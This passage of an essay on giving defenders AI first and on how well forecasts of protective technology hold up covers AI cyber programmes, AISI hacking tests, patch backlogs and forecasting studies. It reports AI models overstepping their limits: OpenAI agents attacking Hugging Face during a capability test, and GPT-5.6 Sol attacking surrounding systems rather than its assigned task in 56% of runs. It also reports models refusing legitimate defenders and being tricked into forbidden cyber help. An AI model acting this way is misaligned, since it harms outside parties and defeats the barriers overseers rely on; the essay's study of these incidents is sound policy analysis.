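Giving defenders early access to AI fits only part of this programme, because it favours defence but lets a company decide who counts as a defender. Giving the model to everyone would spread power more evenly, but attackers would get it too.

Buterin, the best-known advocate of accelerating defence, was most persuaded by the objection from people who work on AI safety that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there isn't enough time to build all these defences, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous technology. He responded with proposals for legal liability. One would make the owners of computers liable if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to cause a catastrophe, which would give the owners a strong reason to improve their security. If liability was not enough,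 he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* questions whether defensive technologies are good in themselves, because they preserve the status quo, which may be bad. For example, research that makes AI harder to trick protects ordinary users, but it would also help a dictator whose AI monitors dissidents. This objection matters less for patches to common software, since dissidents and officials often use the same browsers and phones.

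### Does technology change the balance at all?

Some people doubt that AI will greatly change the contest between hackers and defenders. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and people have adopted the internet, encryption and smartphones, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. The sceptics also point out that American military spending on cyber security rose by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy as a whole but roughly in line with the part of it that was online. Similarly, they find almost no long-run trend in the share of people killed in war between 1400 and 2013. Their tentative explanation is that a new tool rarely helps only one side, because attackers have to defend themselves too.

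The main objection is that spending and deaths don't measure the offence–defence balance. Cannons made castles much easier to capture, but rulers responded by building different fortifications and fighting different wars, so the death rate needn't have changed. Steady losses from hacking could likewise mean that attackers got much better and defenders spent enough to keep up. A technology can also make lone attackers more dangerous without much changing the balance between states, as explosives did.

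Long-run averages are also a poor guide to a period of a few months. Even if defence catches up within two years, terrible attacks could still happen in the meantime. The historical record is more useful as a reason to doubt that AI will give either side a lasting advantage, including the "permanent advantage for defenders" that Anthropic hopes for in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### What AI can do in tests

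The best public test of automated repair was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of code without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together the systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Patches in the final took an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152.

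The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs, according to CyberScoop. That gap is significant because much of the software that other software runs on, including most of Linux, is written in C. The contest also ended once the systems had produced patches, so it couldn't show whether anyone would install them.

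Attack skills have improved just as quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long tasks take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them.

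AISI therefore spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with realistic protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168.

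The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, one standard Windows defence was switched off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve their performance.

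### Who gets access first

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. Instead, it gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that abilities like the model's would soon spread to people who might not use them safely, so defenders had to start immediately. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The free use can cover writing patches as well as finding flaws, but the volunteers who have to review the patches got very little of the money directly.

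In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said it would gradually shift from helping to find flaws to helping to write and install patches. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals who meet its requirements.

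OpenAI took a slightly different approach with GPT-6 Astra. It planned to release the model widely but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune (2026) reports that the first group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others who might not be able to afford it.

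These restrictions also hinder defenders, because a request to test one's own network can look like a request to attack someone else's. Many defenders found that AI models often refused to help them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra also sometimes failed to refuse when it should have. When OpenAI tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards for when the model fails to refuse, but a determined attacker might still get help from Astra without waiting for an unrestricted model.

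Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as an important source of revenue. That is a reason to want evidence from someone who isn't selling the product, though it doesn't make OpenAI's forecast wrong.

### How long the head start lasts

Open-weight models limit how long the defenders' head start can last. Anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer can't take it back. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one at hacking, attackers no longer need the restricted one.

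In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. The results on long attacks are weaker evidence because AISI had only a few simulated networks, but those attacks may be closer to what a real attacker has to do. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, based on a combined index of cyber tests from Epoch AI.

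If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its estimate came from comparisons with older models and Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. A joint British and American test in July supports that caution. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the newest closed models. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot has since released the weights, TechInformed reports.

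Defenders can't use the whole lag, because arranging access takes up some of it. Organisations outside the programme start even later. The 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June had already lost almost two months.

### Repairs and attacks so far

The most detailed figures on repairs come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. The security mailing list Openwall (2026) recorded the totals for May, so we can see how they changed over the following five months.

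| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share that had been patched doubled. Maintainers released about 3.2 patches a day over this period. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

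The real backlog is smaller than 4,458. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the reports without having an outside firm check them, and some of these may be false alarms. Some flaws are real but not worth fixing, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But even if only a quarter of the backlog needed repair, fixing that quarter would take about 11 months at the same pace, longer than any of the estimates of the open-weight lag.

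The backlog of flaws awaiting review before they are reported is even larger. By November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94% of those to be real, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix.

Outsiders can check only part of this. About three weeks after the dashboard opened, VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, found 27 fixed flaws listed there, although Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories. Some gap was inevitable because Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to install patches, and it has since published many more flaws. But the dashboard counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release the patch, and nobody has published how many machines have installed these patches.

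There is much less evidence about attacks. Separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a better-written fake email to a largely automated break-in. On the defensive side, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A few cases like these can't show whether attacks have become more or less successful overall.

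Estimates of total losses also can't show whether defenders prevented some of them. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year but says the figure is hard to estimate. If defenders had prevented 5% of that, the $25 billion saved could easily be smaller than the error in the estimate.

### Tests that caused real breaches

A company has to measure how dangerous a model is before deciding who should have access to it. Such tests are meant to protect people from AI hacking, but in 2026 they led to real breaches. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

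OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But developers usually have to turn such safeguards off to test a model's full abilities. The model is then at its most dangerous, and only the barrier around the test protects everyone else. AISI's misconfigured router did no harm outside the simulation, but it shows that even specialists make mistakes when they build these barriers.

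After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, isolated its systems more strictly and added monitoring. It also built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the simulation around one known incident, and the next failure may look different.

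It would be a mistake to stop testing, because governments and companies would then learn what a model can do only after its release. The tests also help defenders directly. While OpenAI was measuring Astra's skills, the model found two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. But testing risks a breach, and that risk grows as models improve.

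### How to tell whether defenders have gained

The most useful measurement would compare two delays: the time from the discovery of a serious flaw until most affected machines have the patch, and the time until attackers start using the flaw. Defenders gain if the first delay becomes shorter than the second for more of the flaws that matter. Counts of discovered flaws or uninstalled patches can't show this.

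Researchers could also test the forecast fairly directly with the same tools attackers use. Each time a stronger open-weight model is released, they could run it in isolation against copies of widely used software, in the versions people have installed. If the head start worked, each new model should find fewer serious flaws in these versions than it would in those from before the programme began. The difference would show how much of the danger defenders had removed before attackers could exploit it.

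It is harder to establish whether early access caused any improvement. Comparing organisations that joined Project Glasswing in April with similar ones that joined in June or not at all may mislead, because Anthropic chose its first partners for their especially important software, and many of them already had excellent security teams. When there isn't enough capacity to admit equally important organisations all at once, it would be fairer to choose among them at random and compare those admitted first with the rest.

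Reports of successful break-ins would be more informative if they recorded how the attacker got in. If most attackers use flaws that already have patches, money should go to installing those patches, but if most use previously unknown flaws, finding more of them is still worthwhile. The total number of reported attacks is a poor guide because better detection raises it even when defenders are doing well.

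Laboratory tests could also come closer to measuring the balance between attack and defence. AISI has said it plans to add active defences to its simulated networks. It could then give both sides the same model, vary how many weeks the defender has to prepare, and measure how much the extra time matters.

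## What the cases share, and how good such forecasts are

Nobody knows yet whether defenders will gain from getting strong AI first, and several older cases are also unresolved, but enough has happened to compare where the forecasts went wrong. Anyone who funds a protective technology is betting that somebody can build it, that the funding will speed it up, that it will work in use, that the research won't also advance the danger, and that nobody will react in a way that cancels the gain. The comparison below has separate rows for CFCs and solar power, the two substitutes.

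| Case | What people forecast | What happened | Which forecast failed | When the error showed | Could people correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC refrigerants | A refrigerant that wouldn't poison or burn anyone | Safe indoors, but it damaged the ozone layer | None of the five exactly | After 44 years | Yes, but Antarctic ozone needs almost 80 years to recover |
| Solar power | Subsidies would make a clean substitute cheap | Prices fell faster than most forecasters expected | None so far; only the amounts were wrong | Within a few years | Yes, governments could cut subsidies within months |
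| Missile defence | A shield would make its owner safer | Russia dropped a ban on multiple warheads; Star Wars never worked | Others' reactions, and for Star Wars whether anyone could build it | A day after the US left the ABM Treaty | Partly; the treaty limited shields for 30 years, but multiple warheads stayed |
| Brain emulation before AI | Copied humans might come before AI and be easier to trust | Language models came first | Arriving in time | Within about eight years | There was little to correct, since nobody had seriously tried |
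| Starting dangerous research early | A visible effort would make society prepare | Society began to prepare, but companies also raced | Others' reactions, in part | Within about two years | Partly; political interest revived in 2026 |
| Human feedback | The method would make AI easier to control | It also made chatbots useful and attracted investors | Not advancing the danger, though people dispute how much it did | After about five years | No, because the method is public |
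| AI for defenders first | Defenders would repair flaws before attackers found them | AI found flaws much faster than people patched them | Undecided; working in use is the most doubtful | The backlog showed within weeks | Still possible, by paying for patching |

The problem with CFC-12 doesn't fit well under any of the five forecasts. Midgley's team built it, it cooled food without poisoning anyone, and no rival reacted to it, but it created a danger of its own. A funder therefore also needs to forecast that the technology won't cause some new and serious harm. This sixth forecast is especially hard to check because nobody knows which harms to look for.

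### Who could have caught the errors

Only an atmospheric chemist could have caught the physical effect that everyone missed with CFCs, and in 1930 probably not even an atmospheric chemist.

Rivals' responses are easier to foresee, because rivals often announce them. The Russian parliament had approved START II on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived, so the loss of START II in 2002 shouldn't have surprised anyone in Washington. Officials more often misjudged the timing or form of a response. For example, they expected the first Soviet multiple warheads several years too early.

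Brain emulation fell behind an approach that few people in 2014 expected to lead to general AI. Better knowledge of neuroscience wouldn't have improved the forecasts much, because a specialist can estimate how much work one approach still needs without knowing whether another needs less.

Drexler's argument was right about the public's first reaction. ChatGPT alarmed people and governments began to prepare, but the argument included no reason to think the alarm would last. Christiano and Habryka both knew the history well and still disagreed, after a long exchange, about how large the spillover from human feedback was. Some errors of this kind may never show up clearly.

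People noticed errors fastest when somebody had to pay for them, as German households did for solar power. Noticing quickly isn't always enough, though. ChatGPT was clearly popular within months of its release, but by then nobody could withdraw the methods behind it.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

About half the forecasts in the table failed, but the failure rate for all such forecasts is probably lower, because people write about striking failures such as CFCs and rarely about successes such as a guard rail that worked.

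Suppose people developed 200 technologies to make the world safer and 20 of them backfired, a failure rate of 10%. If historians write about half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, they will produce 10 case studies of failure and 9 of success. A reader of all 19 would estimate the failure rate at over 50%.

Even six cases drawn at random would be too few to estimate how often such forecasts fail. If three of them failed, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 12% to 88%. These six also aren't independent. OpenAI is prominent in three of them, and the AI cases partly share a single surprise, the success of language models.

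### Studies that graded many forecasts

Calculating a failure rate requires a list of forecasts written in advance and graded in full by someone else. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century, and Richard Albright graded the list in 2002. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that he judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication correct, but less than about half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that computers were easier to forecast because their costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

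Fye and co-authors set a harder test in 2013. Each forecast named a year, and it succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after that year. A ten-year forecast, for example, could be up to three years early or late. Of the forecasts for the next ten years, 38–39% succeeded, compared with only 14% of those for 11 years or more. The longer forecasts did worse even though the test gave them a wider window.

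Kott and Perconti, who work at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much better result. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if any developed country had the technology by then as a thoroughly tested system, a product for sale or equipment in use. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

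There are reasons to discount the 0.76. The study dates from 2018, two years before the forecasts were due. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to grade and removed qualifications such as "if research makes enough progress". Their list also contains opposite forecasts about lasers and electromagnetic guns, so a planner who relied on the whole list would have received conflicting advice. Nobody scored how obvious each forecast was in the 1990s.

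They consider it a more serious limitation that they didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them. This is a large omission for safety, because a planner who correctly expects nine weapons but misses a tenth may lose a war despite a good forecasting score.

Most of the gap between 14% and 0.76 probably exists because the graders used different criteria for success. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a technology would arrive in 2020, and it arrived in 2008. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success, but Fye and co-authors would count it as a failure because their window for a 24-year forecast runs only from about 2013 to 2027.

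The harder test is the relevant one for anyone trying to influence the order of arrival. Suppose a funder expects protection in year 10 and the danger in year 13, and each date has a typical error (standard deviation) of three years. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, protection has a 76% chance of coming first. If the typical error is six years, the chance falls to 64%. Errors that move both dates equally, such as a boom that speeds up a whole industry, do not change the order.

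### How forecasts of AI have done

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in short-term forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

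A larger test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Participants had assigned probabilities to various levels of AI performance, so the graders could look up the probability each group had given the level AI reached.

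| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts may have done better on the AI questions because they were more hopeful about the technology, rather than because they understood it better. They were also more hopeful about climate technologies, and there it made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.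 Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which makes such rules harder to beat. The median of all participants' forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

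More recent evaluations are mixed. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, probably about the same survey, adds that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The Cybench error matters for the plan to give defenders AI first because it concerns how soon attackers will have powerful tools.

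Other forecasts looked too low almost as soon as people made them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, though, so the difference between one correct answer and five looked large in percentage terms.

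*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2026. One question asked about the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI could complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the research group METR estimated 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That doesn't yet make the forecast wrong, but AI was already within 18 minutes of it with more than seven months left in the year.

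### Arriving is not the same as protecting

All these studies grade forecasts on whether a technology arrived, when it arrived or how well it performed, but seldom on whether it made anyone safer. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about protective equipment scored 0.67, which shows that much of the equipment existed but not whether fewer soldiers died. Kott and Perconti deliberately kept technology separate from politics, which makes grading easier but leaves out the enemy's reaction.

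A funder needs to know how outcomes would differ with and without the grant. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but have been tested much less on conditional ones, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse.

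Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. Suppose wars are more common in the years after a country builds a missile shield. Someone could use this to forecast wars accurately even if shields never caused any, because frightened countries are more likely both to build shields and to get into wars. A funder who took the forecast as advice might cancel a harmless shield.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), a report by an Open Philanthropy researcher, describes two small studies that come closer to the question. In a 2023 survey by Rhys, participants forecast the effects of programmes to help poor countries after two to nine years. Superforecasters and academics who studied these programmes made equally good single guesses, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range. In a 2014 project led by Gary Ackerman, experts estimated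 the chance that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their estimates add up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, and apparently one took place. These results are mildly encouraging, but neither study involved a new technology whose makers and enemies were still adapting to it.

### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Some philosophers think better methods can't solve the problem. Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who predicted a discovery in full would already have made it, so nobody could predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on discoveries.

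CFCs fit Popper's argument closely, since a full forecast in 1930 would have needed the chemistry that Molina and Rowland worked out in 1974. But a useful forecast can be much less detailed than a discovery. Cryptographers could prepare for quantum computers without knowing how to build one, because they knew what such a machine would do to existing codes. Popper himself accepted conditional predictions, such as what will happen if a government imposes a price control. His argument is strongest against claims that a forecast leaves out nothing important.

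David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has spread so widely that change is slow and expensive. Sandberg infers that the people affected are rarely aware of a technology when they could influence it most. In 1930, General Motors could have dropped CFC-12 at little cost. By 1974, when the first warning came, a large industry depended on CFCs.

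Collingridge himself gave the best reply to his dilemma. Some technologies remain much easier to change than others, so people can prefer those. The dilemma is also only a tendency. Governments could still adjust solar subsidies when the industry was large, and the Montreal Protocol worked despite the size of the CFC industry, partly because the chemical companies could sell the substitutes.

### Cluelessness

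In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that the foreseeable effects of any action, not only of research, are a tiny part of the total. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. Almost any action changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the person acting cannot foresee its largest effects. If the right action is the one with the best consequences, it seems nobody ever knows which action is right.

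Hilary Greaves answered much of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but killing her might too, and we have no reason to think one is more likely to do so than the other. Such effects cancel out when someone calculates which action is better on average, so the answer depends on the foreseeable effects.

Greaves thought a harder problem remained, which she called complex cluelessness. Sometimes there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and no obvious way to weigh them. Research on human feedback is an example. There are real arguments both that it gave safety researchers a head start and that it started a race, so it would be arbitrary to assume that these effects cancel.

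Suppose a grant directly lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Other people's reactions could add as much as 3 points of risk or remove as much as 2, depending on which equally defensible assumptions one makes. The net effect could be anywhere from 2 points more risk to 3 points less. Someone who won't choose among these assumptions can't say whether the grant is better than doing nothing.

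The best reply is that investigation can narrow the range. If it showed that reactions would add at most half a point, the grant would be worthwhile on every remaining assumption. Doing nothing also has unknown effects, so complex cluelessness doesn't favour caution over action.

Andreas Mogensen took the argument furthest in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He argued that if people should call one option better only when it is better on every reasonable set of probabilities, they may be unable to say that giving to an effective malaria charity is better than paying for treats for sick children. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the rule. Someone could instead assign a single probability to each outcome, as people do when they bet or buy insurance, and accept that the numbers are partly arbitrary. This allows a decision but doesn't improve the forecast, and two careful people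 may still disagree about whether an effect is good or bad.

### Is "protective" a stable category?

Nielsen reports that when he asks well-informed people whether a technology makes the world safer, many find the answer obvious but give opposite answers. For example, some think brain–computer interfaces are protective because they might help humans keep up with AI, while others think companies or governments could use them to control people's minds. Bostrom listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk in 2002, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen also points out that an invader could use a vaccine offensively by protecting its own side before releasing a disease.

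This doubt dates back to at least 1955, when the mathematician John von Neumann wrote, in a passage Clancy quotes, that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought attempts to keep them apart would break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years' separation could be valuable if powerful AI is near.

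Nielsen thinks the effects of existing technologies are often reasonably clear, and gives flame-retardant building materials as an example. Even this example is awkward, because asbestos was a popular flame-retardant building material and the World Health Organization blames it for more than 200,000 deaths a year.

The category may still be useful despite these disagreements. Much of the confusion comes from asking whether a device is protective without specifying who will have it, when, and what else they will have. Submarine missiles may calm a crisis if they belong to a country that fears a surprise attack, but may help another country start a war. A forecast about a particular technology, owner and period can be right or wrong, whereas "vaccines are protective" is only a good rule of thumb. Nielsen recommends that people keep re-evaluating such judgements and get independent opinions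 from varied sources. This is sensible, though a funder who does so may have to stop a project halfway.

### When effects can be anticipated

Sandberg is more hopeful, at least where a risk follows from a defining feature, progress comes in small steps, or the technology spreads slowly. Research that makes dangerous viruses more transmissible obviously carries a risk of accidents. The steadily falling price of reading DNA suggests that it will be almost impossible for people to keep their genomes private. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to see how people died in them and add safety features.

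He expects worse forecasts when a technology's important effects are indirect, or when it has so many uses that its good and bad effects are thoroughly mixed. He also warns that the approach meets opposition wherever one side's gain is, or seems to be, another's loss. Missile defence and general-purpose AI are therefore hard cases by his standards, and solar power is an easy one.

CFCs are an exception. Their danger followed from a defining feature, their chemical stability, and they spread over decades, which should have given people time to notice. But until Lovelock built his detector, nobody could measure traces of them in the air. Sandberg's conditions should also require that someone can observe the harm and has a reason to look for it.

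### When the verdict depends on whose forecast is right

Clancy shows most clearly how much can depend on the choice of forecaster. He asks whether speeding up science as a whole does more good than harm, if at some point it lets small groups make viruses far deadlier than natural ones. An extra year of science brings health and income sooner, but also adds a year of exposure to this danger.

He begins with a parent who could delay science by a year and cares equally about one child and one grandchild. Let d be the chance of dying from a man-made catastrophe during the extra dangerous year. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefit goes to the grandchild, whose lifetime welfare rises by a fraction x through higher income and y through longer life. Science does more good than harm if

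2d < x + y.

Clancy estimates x at 0.125% and y at 0.261%, so the break-even risk is (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2, or about 0.19% a year. His fuller models give 0.13% to 0.15%. He then derives the expected risk from the 2022 tournament, getting about 0.002% a year from the superforecasters' answers and about 0.04% from the biosecurity experts'. Both are below the break-even risk, so faster science is better on either group's forecasts if deaths are all that matter.

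The answer changes when he includes human extinction, because extinction also destroys the long-run future. He measures the value of that future in years of the present world's total welfare. The net benefits in the table follow from his other figures.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk in a dangerous year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Net benefit of a year of science, leaving out extinction | 0.030 years of world welfare | 0.022 years |
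| Faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than | about 19,000 years | 95 years |

The last row is roughly the net benefit divided by the extinction risk. Many people would value humanity's future at more than 95 years like the present one but less than 19,000. For them, faster science is good if the superforecasters are right and bad if the experts are. A simpler model of health raises the thresholds to about 91,000 and 472 years, which narrows the disagreement only slightly. Some other assumptions, such as whether the dangerous period starts immediately or in 15 years, hardly change the results. But faster science is worthwhile at much higher levels of risk if the dangerous discoveries have already been made, or if it also ends the dangerous period sooner.

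Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates for three reasons. Participants who were best at predicting others' answers, and so may have understood the arguments better, tended to give lower odds of extinction. People who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds to disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. The few track records he found, including Ackerman's, slightly favour lower estimates or superforecasters.

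These reasons have weakened since Clancy wrote in 2024. When the Forecasting Research Institute later graded the tournament, it found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks. The superforecasters' record is therefore a poor reason to trust their extinction estimates. They also underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, and Clancy thinks AI could make biological weapons easier to develop. But only 14 biosecurity experts took part, so their estimate is shaky too.

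Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right. If the experts are right instead, he thinks there is an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and a separate even chance that faster science would reduce the risk by ending the dangerous period sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk, so he concludes that faster science is very probably good.

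A 6% chance of a large loss can still outweigh a 94% chance of a small gain. Clancy acknowledges this but doesn't do the calculation, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. On his own figures, 6.25% of 1 in 4,375 is an extinction risk of 1 in 70,000. Someone who values the future at more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare would then oppose faster science, even while thinking the superforecasters are probably right. This calculation leaves out the worlds in which faster science ends the dangerous period sooner. Clancy considers those just as likely, and if faster science reduces risk enough in them, the same person would support it.

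## Choosing research when its effect on safety is uncertain

Two careful people can use Clancy's calculation and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about one very small probability. Funders who can't settle such a disagreement still have to decide what to pay for. Several people have proposed rules for deciding, and each works well under some conditions and badly under others.

### Distrust long arguments

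Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2014 blog post that people who care about the far future should look for things that are clearly good now, even if they can't say how the benefit would reach future generations. He thought they should mostly not act on speculative arguments about the far future. In his view, the practical approach had a far better record. People solving practical problems had developed the steam engine, and he knew of few great benefits that came from acting on a theory about the distant future. Practical work also shows its results sooner, so people learn more from it.

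Readers soon contrasted Karnofsky's view with the chapter on technology strategy in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out that summer, though he wasn't replying to the book. The chapter recommends projects that help only if many things go as expected. If the case for a protective technology depends on five independent forecasts, and a funder is 80% sure of each, the chance that all five are right is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Better schools or more honest government could help in many ways, so their value depends less on any single forecast.

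The rule works best when nobody can test the steps of the argument. The case for brain emulation depended on how safe a copied human would be and how dangerous a second transition would be, and nobody could test either one.

A long argument can be reliable, though, if people can check its steps one at a time. Molina and Rowland's argument that gases from spray cans could damage the ozone layer had several steps, but chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory and look for the gases in the air. A rule against acting on long arguments would have delayed action until the ozone hole appeared.

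Broad improvements can also do harm. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that faster economic growth increases the risk from AI, while others argue that it reduces the risk. Clancy faced the same uncertainty about science as a whole. A funder who chooses broad projects over narrow ones may therefore still not know whether the money helps.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI. By 2016 Open Philanthropy, which he then led, had made AI risk a priority. The change was consistent with his rule, since an argument may become more convincing as more people examine it. But the rule includes no standard for how convincing an argument has to be before someone should act on it.

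### Try things and correct the mistakes

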